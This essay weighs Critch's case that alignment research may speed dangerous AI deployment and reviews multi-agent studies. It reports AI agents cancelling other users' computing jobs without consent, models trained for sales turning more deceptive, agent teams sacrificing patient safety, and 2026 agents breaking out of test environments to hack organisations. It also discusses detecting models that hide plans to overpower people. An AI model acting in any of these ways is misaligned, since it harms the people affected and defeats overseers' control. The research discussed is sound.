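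*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises the theory on sociological grounds. It finds that Kulveit and colleagues describe many ways for disempowerment to reinforce itself but none for it to provoke resistance, so in their account society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. People respond to what they expect a technology to do to them, often before it has done it. They form movements, and others form movements to oppose them. Countries also adopt technology at different speeds.

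The same criticism applies in part to the Production Web, although Critch imagined citizens demanding a shutdown and governments unwilling to fight a civil war over it. Resistance makes a smooth path to extinction less likely, but it doesn't always make people safer. Jedlička expects that conflict over the approach of powerful AI could itself be among the most serious disruptions.

Some of the critics also forecast very bad outcomes. Davidson's alternative to total disempowerment is often permanent rule by a small elite. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, expects some humans to keep control if alignment is solved, but he finds it plausible that more than half of all people will die in conflicts during the transition to advanced AI, even without misalignment. Critch's definition of existential safety covers outcomes as morally grave as extinction, and some of these outcomes might qualify.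 Obedient AI could therefore contribute to the kind of disaster Critch worries about, even if it doesn't end the way the Production Web scenario describes.

### A single payment or a permanent one

A defender of the theory asked Greenblatt to imagine two competing teams of humans and AI. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. Team B gives its AI the same instruction but adds that the team's humans must stay in charge. The defender predicted that Team A would survive, with no humans in power.

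Greenblatt answered that if alignment is solved, B's condition puts B at almost no disadvantage, because B's AI can gather resources exactly as A's does and let humans eventually decide how to use them. Greenblatt added that keeping people alive is also cheap, since feeding everyone on Earth costs only about 1% of the world's output. Another participant replied that feeding people is a minimal standard, and that companies without human staff would outcompete companies that kept them. Greenblatt granted that most people might lose their jobs, but said this was different from every human losing power.

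He also considered the case where alignment is not yet solved. Suppose that B is equally likely to be anywhere from three months behind A to three months ahead, and that the winner takes everything. B stops for a month to work on safety, which has a 50% chance of success. B still wins the race if it was more than a month ahead, which happens a third of the time. It therefore wins with its humans in control one time in six, compared with one time in two if alignment had already been solved.

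That is a serious loss, but Greenblatt expected it to happen only once. He thought his opponent was assuming an alignment tax that would slow B down forever. In the model, if each new generation of AI delays B by another month, B wins the race a third of the time after one generation and a sixth after two. After three, it can't win, because it was never more than three months ahead.

One of the paper's authors was pessimistic for a similar reason, replying to Davidson that if the alignment tax is high, the world could end up with misaligned AI despite having a solution to alignment. Research that made the tax small or temporary would help prevent this, and that research would be single-principal alignment, which Critch expected to do little for existential safety.

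## What experiments with many AI agents show

Researchers have begun to test how groups of AI agents fare when each agent acts for a different user. If a group does badly, the agents may be serving their own users badly, may lack the skill to cooperate, or may face incentives that make each agent's best choice for its user harmful to the group. Aligning each agent more closely with its user is the natural remedy for the first problem. It does little for agents that can't cooperate, and if the incentives are at fault, it could make things worse.

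*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) separates these causes mathematically. In its example, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway and a coast road. A car might take the motorway although its passenger would prefer the view from the coast road. The cars might get in each other's way because they can't plan or communicate well enough. Or both passengers might want the motorway to themselves, in which case the cars can't satisfy both.

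*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives figures for a similar conflict. Five agents share a server with 20 units of computing. When each asks for 8, the total is twice the limit, and the server cuts each agent to 2. If they had all asked for 4, each would have got 4. But by the same formula, an agent that asks for 4 gets only 1.2 if the others ask for 8, and an agent that asks for 8 gets 5.6 if the others ask for 4. An agent choosing between 4 and 8 therefore does best for its user by asking for 8, whatever the others do.

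Sourbut and colleagues prove that conflicts between agents can destroy almost all the welfare at stake, even if every agent shares its principal's preferences exactly and always makes the best choice available to it. Perfectly aligning each agent with its own principal is therefore not enough, in principle, to prevent these losses. Experiments are needed to find out how often real situations resemble the games in the proof.

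### One agent per user

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tests whether giving each user a separate agent harms the group. The researchers used five recent Claude, GPT and Qwen models and 77 scenarios in which users share something scarce: an overnight computing budget, a queue for adding code fixes to a release, a clinic's calendar, or a group order or booking. They compared a coordinator, a single agent serving everybody, with a team in which each agent serves one user and can message the others. The table shows the results for two Claude models.

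| Shared resource | Opus 5 coordinator | Opus 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for code fixes | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

The first two rows show the value of the completed work as a share of the best possible value. The clinic was already full, so its figures count cases in which an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one. In the group orders and bookings, one user made a special request, such as having only a side dish, and coordinators honoured it about twice as often as teams did.

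Much of this looks like a lack of skill at cooperating. As teams sharing the computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. In the group orders, someone had nearly always sent the special request to the agent placing the order, but that agent often checked out before reading it. When Paliskara and colleagues reran the failed Opus 5 cases with software that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73% succeeded, compared with 46% when rerun without that software.

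The clinic fits the first explanation better, because many agents there served their own patients poorly. Sonnet 5's agents often offered an urgent patient a place on a waiting list or self-care advice, and Opus 5's often booked the patient for a later day. In 80% of the harder cases that Opus 5 missed, at least one agent had all the facts it needed. Instructing the agents to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from other callers and book before ending the call raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 71% to 95%. That was higher than the coordinator's rate with its original instructions.

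Incentives seem to matter less, although the users' requests competed. In the queue for code fixes, at least one user had to miss the release. Yet once Opus 5's agents knew the release manager's priorities, they achieved about 97% of the best possible value, even without a leader. Agents that pursued only their own users' interests would have had little reason to give way.

A group of agents could also score better when it harmed a user. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' computing jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it.

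The experiment doesn't vary how faithfully each agent serves its user, so it can't show that more faithful service harms the group. The coordinator also has an information advantage because it receives every user's request directly. Claude models decided whether an agent had consent to interfere, and Paliskara and colleagues did not check those judgments against human ones.

### Teams that share a goal

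In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found a safety problem that can arise without rival users. They compared a single Claude agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. In one task, the agents wrote software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000.

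No software could meet both goals, so the agents had to decide which one to give up. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the safety goal required treating at least 27, for an average cost of at least $1,445 per patient.

Teams of agents sacrificed safety more often than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases that the software caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was about 35 points for the next two models and 5 points or less for the other two. But capability did not predict the gap in a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to limit misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on that task, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points.

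Srinivasan and colleagues blame diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to others. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished sepsis software, notice the missed patients and try to fix the fault. Once the analysis accounted for these three behaviours, the single agent's estimated advantage over the team shrank from 24 points to 4, a difference that could be due to chance. The pattern was much weaker for the recommender. This kind of analysis also can't prove that the behaviours caused the gap.

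The most dependable remedy was for the manager to name one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change anybody's code, and also write a safety specification for the whole team. The lead alone helped some models much more than others, and the specification alone had a smaller and less consistent effect. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help.

Every agent worked for the same principal towards the same goals, so rival incentives can't explain this failure of cooperation. It belongs in the one/many row of Critch's grid, where he placed none of his ten research areas. A company that has aligned a model can still get a less safe result from nine copies of it. Customers might not force the company to fix this, because the teams' software, though it missed more patients, cost less to run. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, so other companies' models may behave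 differently.

### Training agents to serve one side

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the variable in Critch's argument, because it changes whose interests the agents pursue. In its main game, two agents repeatedly divide ten coins. In each round the coins are worth 10 apiece to one agent and 1 apiece to the other, and the roles vary. The agents exchange messages, and then each states how many coins it wants. If both demand all ten, they get five each, and the average payoff is 27.5. If the agent that values the coins less lets the other take all ten, the average is 50.

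Piche and colleagues trained some copies of a small Qwen model on their own payoffs alone and others on the pair's combined payoff. The table shows the average payoff per agent per round.

| | Partner trained on its own payoff | Partner trained on the total |
|---|---|---|
| Agent trained on its own payoff | 27.5 | 50.6 |
| Agent trained on the total | 17.5 | 49.9 |

An agent earns more if it was trained selfishly, whichever partner it meets. Against a generous partner, the gain is only 0.7, but if both sides train their agents selfishly, each earns 27.5 instead of 49.9. Llama and Gemma models also became greedy when trained on their own payoffs. This is an almost pure case of the incentive explanation and the best experimental support for Critch's worry.

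However, the selfishly trained agents did not serve their own side especially well. Piche and colleagues also tried a training method that accounts for how a partner will respond. It produced agents that mostly cooperated with cooperative partners and punished greedy ones. These agents earned 41.6 with each other, and a greedy partner could earn only 30.0 against them. An agent that is better at pursuing one user's long-term interests can therefore be better for the group too. The method isn't reliable yet, since two of the eight training runs still produced greedy agents. It also requires information about the partner's payoffs during training, which rival companies may not want to share.

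### Users who copy success

Reciprocity is harder in a large anonymous crowd. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instructed small Claude, Gemini and GPT models to be either selfish or public-spirited and had them write strategies for three games. They then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and instructions of users with higher payoffs. In the table, 0% welfare is the worst total payoff the game allows and 100% is the best.

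| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Public-spirited users, groups of 4 | Public-spirited users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying for a public good | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Averting a shared disaster | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Harvesting a renewable resource | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

The public-good game doubles every contribution and divides it equally among the group. Contributors get back half of what they put in when the group has 4 members, but only about 3% when it has 64. Small groups also sometimes consist entirely of public-spirited users, and others then copy their success.

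Gemini assistants instructed to be selfish still often cooperated in the public-good game, so groups made up entirely of them did fairly well. Groups of selfish GPT assistants came close to the worst possible result. But when users in groups of 64 copied the choices of more successful users, 65% ended up with selfish GPT assistants and 16% with selfish Gemini ones. A developer that restrains its assistants for the common good could therefore lose users to one that does not.

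This simulation supports the incentive explanation, but it leaves out much of what keeps people cooperating. The assistants couldn't communicate or recognise one another, and the users cared only about payoffs. Incentives also don't fully determine what a model does. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compared 25 models in the same game with the same prompt. GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time.

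### Agents that fail their own users

Some of the losses in simulated markets come from agents that represent their users badly. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market in which some agents shop for consumers and others sell for businesses. With ideal search results, the best models came close to the highest possible welfare, but performance fell sharply as the market grew. Every model strongly favoured the first offer it received, so responding quickly helped a seller 10 to 30 times as much as having a better product. An agent that served its shopper well would compare the offers, so better service to single users would improve this market.

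Agents also have difficulty staying loyal to one person when other people talk to them. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) tested 13 models that represented one person while someone else pressed them to act against that person's interests. Special instructions and further training could reduce the harm, but the models then tended to refuse too much. These agents would need to be better aligned with the one person they represent before anyone could attribute a bad result to their loyalty.

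In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) found that training models for success can harm people outside the transaction. In their simulations, training that raised sales by 6.3% also raised deceptive marketing by 14.0%. In simulated elections, a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation. These results fit Critch's account of competition, but the models were also failing to do what their users asked, since they became more deceptive even when instructed to stay truthful.

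### From low scores to extinction

A very low welfare score in these games can mean a mild outcome. In the public-good game, players who all keep their money get 1 unit each per round, and players who all contribute get 2. Welfare of 4% means an average of about 1.04 units each. The few who contribute lose most of what they put in, but the group as a whole has only missed a possible gain, and its total is still slightly higher than it would be without the public good.

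The harvesting game is closer to the Production Web, because the resource runs out for good if everybody harvests intensively in the first round. But the game has no government that could ration the harvest, and the players can't change the rules after seeing the danger. It therefore can't test Shulman's argument that governments would use such powers to step in.

The simulations could also understate the danger. Their agents controlled no weapons or factories, and most runs covered a short task or a few dozen rounds, too little time for people to become dependent on the agents. Several of the studies used small, cheap models. Nobody knows how to estimate the probability of extinction from results such as a missed appointment or a bad division of coins, and adding more agents to the same game would not solve that problem.

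The remedies may not work outside the experiments either. In the experiments on teams, the researchers could appoint a leader, rewrite every agent's instructions or block the checkout button. Paliskara and colleagues warn that nobody may be able to make such changes where agents meet without a common organiser. A government could impose such rules on rival companies in its own country, but the United States and China would first have to agree on who makes them.

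## What the argument implies for choosing research

A researcher who accepts that alignment work speeds deployment may still be right to do it, depending on how much danger the work removes and whether someone else would have removed it anyway.

### Three kinds of progress

In a comment on Critch's 2020 post, Vanessa Kosoy restated his argument in terms of three kinds of progress: making AI more capable, aligning one system with one user, and aligning all AI systems collectively with society.

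If capability advances faster than single-user alignment, powerful AI serves nobody and the future contains almost nothing people value. If single-user alignment keeps up but alignment with society does not, AI serves a small minority, which takes absolute power and abuses it. Rival factions may also go to war. If both keep up, the future is good for everyone. Kosoy thought the second outcome was arguably better than the first, with possible exceptions.

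The best research priority depends on several unknowns. Researchers should work on alignment with society if single-user alignment will be ready in time without extra help, but on single-user alignment if it is hard and solving it would make the rest easy. Progress on the social problem may be impossible until single-user alignment reaches some milestone. The priority also depends on how bad the middle outcome is for people outside the elite, because the worse it is, the less they gain from escaping only the first outcome.

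Critch's premises address two of these unknowns. Premise 5 is that industry will supply single-user alignment, and premise 4 implies that the middle outcome can end in extinction, which would make it about as bad as the first. Neither premise covers how hard the two problems are or how much one depends on the other. Kosoy wanted more detailed arguments before making alignment with society the main focus.

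Christiano asked how the middle outcome would come about, since firms and governments could use single-user methods to serve their shareholders and citizens, and a group that had already seized power would have little reason to adopt techniques for sharing it. Kosoy answered that it depends on how much more power additional investment brings. If only an enormous investment produces very powerful AI, whoever controls that one system controls everything, so it has to be democratic by design or have very secure access controls. If there are many powerful systems but far fewer than people, companies and governments can use their capital to gain power until everyone else is irrelevant. Kosoy thought regulation was arguably the only way to prevent this. If personal AI systems are collectively as powerful as those of companies and governments, nobody needs a method for serving many users at once,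 but the systems still have to coordinate well.

Kosoy added that if single-user alignment is flawed, it might be better for AI systems to be bad at coordinating, presumably because misaligned systems could cooperate against people. Research on cooperation could therefore do harm if it advances faster than the alignment research that Critch scored lowest.

### A break-even calculation

The numbers in this example are invented because nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose an extra year of preparation would cut existential risk by 1 percentage point. A project that brings deployment forward by one week then adds 1/52 of a point, or about 0.02 points, to the risk. The project is better than doing nothing if it cuts the risk from misaligned systems by more than that.

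The table shows how much risk a project has to remove to break even under other assumptions.

| Value of a year's preparation | Deployment 1 week earlier | 4 weeks earlier | 16 weeks earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.03 |
| 1 point | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| 5 points | 0.10 | 0.38 | 1.54 |

A project that removes 0.2 points of risk passes easily if a year is worth 1 point and deployment comes four weeks earlier, but fails if a year is worth 5 points or deployment comes sixteen weeks earlier. Sixteen weeks was Habryka's highest estimate of the acceleration from the whole release of ChatGPT, and Christiano guessed that his own four years at OpenAI had saved only a few days. Most projects would affect both speed and safety much less, so the useful figure is the risk removed per week of acceleration.

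The same calculation works for a whole field. Research that halved Shah's 10% risk of an existentially bad failure of intent alignment would remove 5 percentage points. If a year of preparation is worth 1 point, the research would be worthwhile unless it brought deployment forward by more than five years. If a year is worth 5 points, the limit is one year. Alignment research as a whole would therefore do net harm only if preparation time were very valuable or the research removed little of the danger.

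A project can be better than doing nothing and still be worse than something else the researcher could do. Suppose an alignment project removes 0.10 points of risk and adds 0.02 by leaving less time before deployment, but companies would soon have done 90% of the work anyway. The researcher contributes 10% of the net 0.08 points, or 0.008. A project on cooperation between rival AI systems removes only 0.03 points, but others would have done just 10% of it, so the researcher contributes 0.027, more than three times as much. If companies would have done only half of the alignment project, the researcher would contribute 0.04 points by working on it, and it would be the better choice.

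So if Critch is right about what companies will do, he can advise researchers to choose other work without showing that alignment research is harmful. A researcher's talents could still make alignment research the better choice for them. Shah thought the difference between the two topics usually mattered much less than a person's interest in each, and Critch emphatically agreed.

### Will companies do the work anyway?

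In his interview with the Future of Life Institute, Critch sorted problems by when solving them would become profitable. Making AI serve a customer was already profitable, and he expected transparency, fairness and accountability to become so over the next decade or so. He also expected public anger to make companies work on any safety problem that was obviously their job. That leaves the problems that are nobody's job, such as a coordination failure among three industries.

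Critch later told Christiano that he would change his mind, and advise more researchers to work on making alignment easier and cheaper, if trillion-dollar technology companies stopped trying to make their systems do what the companies want. He did not expect that to happen. He also did not want Christiano to quit, since companies still needed people working on alignment. His advice was for newcomers, especially those who would otherwise have worked on making AI more capable.

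Christiano replied that the companies in Critch's Production Web story are trying to control their systems and failing. This is a good objection to Critch's test, which measures effort. Companies might spend billions on a problem and still not solve it before they deploy. Extra researchers could make a difference in that case. They would make little difference if the companies were going to solve the problem with their own spending anyway, or if it was too hard for anyone to solve in time.

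Shah drew a different conclusion, guessing that one more technical researcher would do more good on intent alignment. He thought his 10% estimate might mean that he and Critch agreed about how strongly companies were motivated to solve alignment. If so, they disagreed mainly about governance, where Shah was much more optimistic that society's default solutions would be good enough. Premise 5 alone therefore doesn't support Critch's ranking, which also requires governments to do their part of the job worse than companies do theirs.

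By 2026, OpenAI had trained a model on conversations in which it was rewarded for honesty and openness to correction. This supports Critch's position, because it shows that at least one commercial laboratory will work on some faults that customers may never notice.

But in 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations, even though the companies had strong legal and commercial reasons to prevent this. After these incidents, Nisan's worry that a product could pass a company's checks and still be dangerous seems more plausible than the idea that incentives will take care of alignment. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) likewise argues that AI safety will not be solved on its own.

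The incidents don't show that an outside researcher would have done better. Companies have the most capable models and the records of how they behave, so perhaps only their staff can properly study some of the unsolved problems. Outside researchers have the best opportunities in work that companies have little reason to do, or would rather outsiders didn't check.

### Choosing between kinds of alignment work

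The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and a co-author recommend areas of research that do little to make AI more capable in general, and they assess each area for this side effect. Learning people's preferences about tasks, such as which of two summaries they like more, does badly by that standard because "humans prefer smarter models". The two would rather teach AI about lasting values such as wellbeing and impartiality, which they expect to stay relevant even if the world changes radically.

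Tuning a model for user satisfaction is therefore the least promising choice, because it improves the product, companies already pay for it, and it mainly corrects faults that users can see. Critch's low score is appropriate for this work.

By this argument, detecting deception is a much better research choice. Hendrycks and his co-author distinguish honesty, which means a model says only what it believes, from truthfulness, which also requires those beliefs to be correct. Making a model right more often makes it more capable, but making it honest doesn't necessarily do so. A reliable lie detector could expose a system that planned to behave well only until it could overpower people.

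This work also has side effects, because a method that finds lies could find knowledge that a model has but doesn't use, which developers could then use. Hendrycks and his co-author suggest studying how a model represents truth instead of questioning it about what it knows. They also acknowledge that existing tools are fragile and that researchers have mostly tested them on artificially provoked lies. A harder problem is that selecting for powerful, honest models might favour models that seek power without representing this about themselves, and a lie detector would miss them because they would not be lying.

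Research on overseeing tasks that people cannot judge could improve safety but also speed deployment. Methods such as debate between AI systems could reveal that impressive work is wrong or dangerous. They could also let companies train AI on difficult research that human raters cannot mark, which would make it more capable and profitable. The safety benefit could easily be larger, since people cannot correct faults they cannot recognise. But a researcher who wants to limit acceleration should prefer methods that catch bad work over methods that mainly supply a better training signal.

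Hendrycks and his co-author also recommend making AI averse to gaining more power than it needs. This limit would probably make a system less capable, so research on it is unlikely to hasten deployment. But they ask what military would want such a system unless other countries accepted the same limit. The research passes their test for side effects partly because few organisations would want to use it. Researchers would be contributing something that companies wouldn't supply, but perhaps no one would adopt it without Critch's treaties.

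Partial success at alignment can be dangerous, which is another reason to look closely at what a method improves. In his talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, Krueger describes a "ditch of danger". Nobody has much reason to deploy a badly aligned system, but as alignment improves, the system becomes useful enough to deploy before it becomes trustworthy. Research that only makes systems more useful takes society into the ditch, while research on recognising untrustworthy systems could help people stay out, or at least know that they are in it.

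### Can aligned AI do the coordination research?

If aligned AI could solve the problems of cooperation, researchers could work on alignment first and leave those problems to the aligned systems. Kosoy suggested that the first aligned systems could design more cooperative ones, and that the first systems would have a motive to become cooperative themselves if they thought there was even a small chance that others would do the same. Shulman also doubted that technical research on many interacting AI systems was very useful now, since smart aligned systems could do it later. He thought the more important coordination problems would come earlier, between the people developing AI.

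Critch objected that people who hadn't worked on social choice themselves would be less able to check AI's answers. William_S, who was otherwise hopeful about using AI in this way, gave the same reason for continuing some human research, and added that people might need adequate solutions before AI could help.

Research is easiest to delegate to AI when people can test the result. If an AI system proposes a way to make a model refuse fewer harmless requests, researchers can try it and count the refusals. Cooperation between countries has no comparable test, because nobody can try out each treaty an AI system proposes to see whether it prevents a war.

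Someone would instead have to judge the proposals on their merits, and people who had stopped doing such research might judge them badly. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* also argues that an "AI scientist" will not solve AI safety.

These are good reasons not to leave the whole job to machines. But AI could help without giving the final answer, by finding flaws in a proposed treaty that people could then check for themselves.

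Christiano favoured two other kinds of work. One was directly improving the relevant institutions, which he considered among the most important things anyone could do. The other was making AI relatively better at tasks that help guide society in a good direction, which he ranked among the most important research outside alignment. He didn't think computer scientists were the best people for either. Another commenter, Sammy Martin, thought technical work on cooperation was still worth doing as a backup because so few people were working on it. Christiano didn't object to a backup, but he wanted to know why Critch considered this work so much more important than alignment even before accounting for how neglected it was.

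### Critch's later views

In 2024, Critch argued in *Safety isn't safety without a social model* that no technical advance in AI safety or alignment is safe in itself, because its effect depends on who uses it and for what. For example, someone could ask an obedient coding assistant to help build an unsafe AGI. He still held that progress on alignment almost always brings powerful AI closer, since companies use that progress to release products and to build better tools for their own developers.

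He had become less certain that speed was bad. He wrote that he was happy with how quickly OpenAI had released GPT-4, because it helped the public come to grips with AI. He also accepted that AGI might sometimes be safer if it arrived before a large stock of computing power had built up for it to exploit suddenly. These concessions weaken premise 3, which treats earlier deployment as a loss of time to prepare. They also bring him closer to Christiano, who had made a similar point about overhangs.

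In the new post, Critch gave interpretability, which had shared his top score in 2020, as an example of safety research that speeds up development. He had always expected companies to profit from interpretability, so this was less of a reversal than it sounds. But he did not rank safe topics in the new post. In a comment, he explained that nobody can adequately check whether purely technical research will help humanity without a model of how people, companies and governments will use it. One reader objected that making AI obedient could still be helpful on average, even if it brought AGI closer and the researcher didn't know who would use it. The break-even calculation supports this objection if misaligned systems are the larger danger.

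Later that year, Critch explained in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* why he had founded a healthcare company. He put the chance that humanity would survive the development of AI at about 15%. He saw a 35% chance that people would lose control of one of the first AGI systems and die out as a result, and a further 50% chance that they would gradually hand the economy over to machines and die out later. In 2021 he had put the chance that a single power would take over the world at 3% at most. The categories don't match exactly, but he had clearly become much more worried about the danger that single-principal alignment is meant to prevent.

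He was glad people were working on obedience, which he thought addressed much of the first danger. He also thought that danger was far less neglected than when he had started working on it. But he did not think obedience could prevent the second danger, because some people would use obedient machines to replace humanity on purpose, or wouldn't care if it happened. From conversations with hundreds of colleagues, he guessed that between 1% and 10% of AI developers felt this way. This estimate is his impression rather than a survey result, and those colleagues may not be typical.

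His figures imply that people survive the first AGI systems in 65% of futures, but that about 77% of those futures still end in extinction. The table compares the effect of removing each danger completely. The last column uses 10% instead of 77%. All the figures depend on the assumption that removing one danger doesn't change the chance of the other.

| | Survival on Critch's figures | Survival if the later danger is 10% |
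|---|---|---|
| Neither danger removed | 15% | 59% |
| Early loss of control removed | 23% | 90% |
| Gradual replacement removed | 65% | 65% |

On Critch's figures, perfect control of the first AGI systems would add only 8 percentage points to humanity's chance of survival, because most of the people it saved would die later. Preventing gradual replacement would add 50 points. If the risk of replacement is instead 10%, controlling the first systems would add about 31 points and preventing replacement only 6 or 7. Shulman's and Davidson's arguments that leaders would notice replacement and stop it are therefore reasons to work on alignment first.

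Critch's recommendations have changed more than his account of the problem. In 2020 he recommended research that would help society govern AI. By 2024 he also wanted a ban on fully automated AI research that could set off an uncontrolled rise in capability. He hoped to reduce the later danger by strengthening industries such as healthcare and farming, which need living humans as customers and so have a commercial reason to lobby for human survival. He still spent 1 to 1.5 working days a week on the risk of losing control of the first AGI systems.
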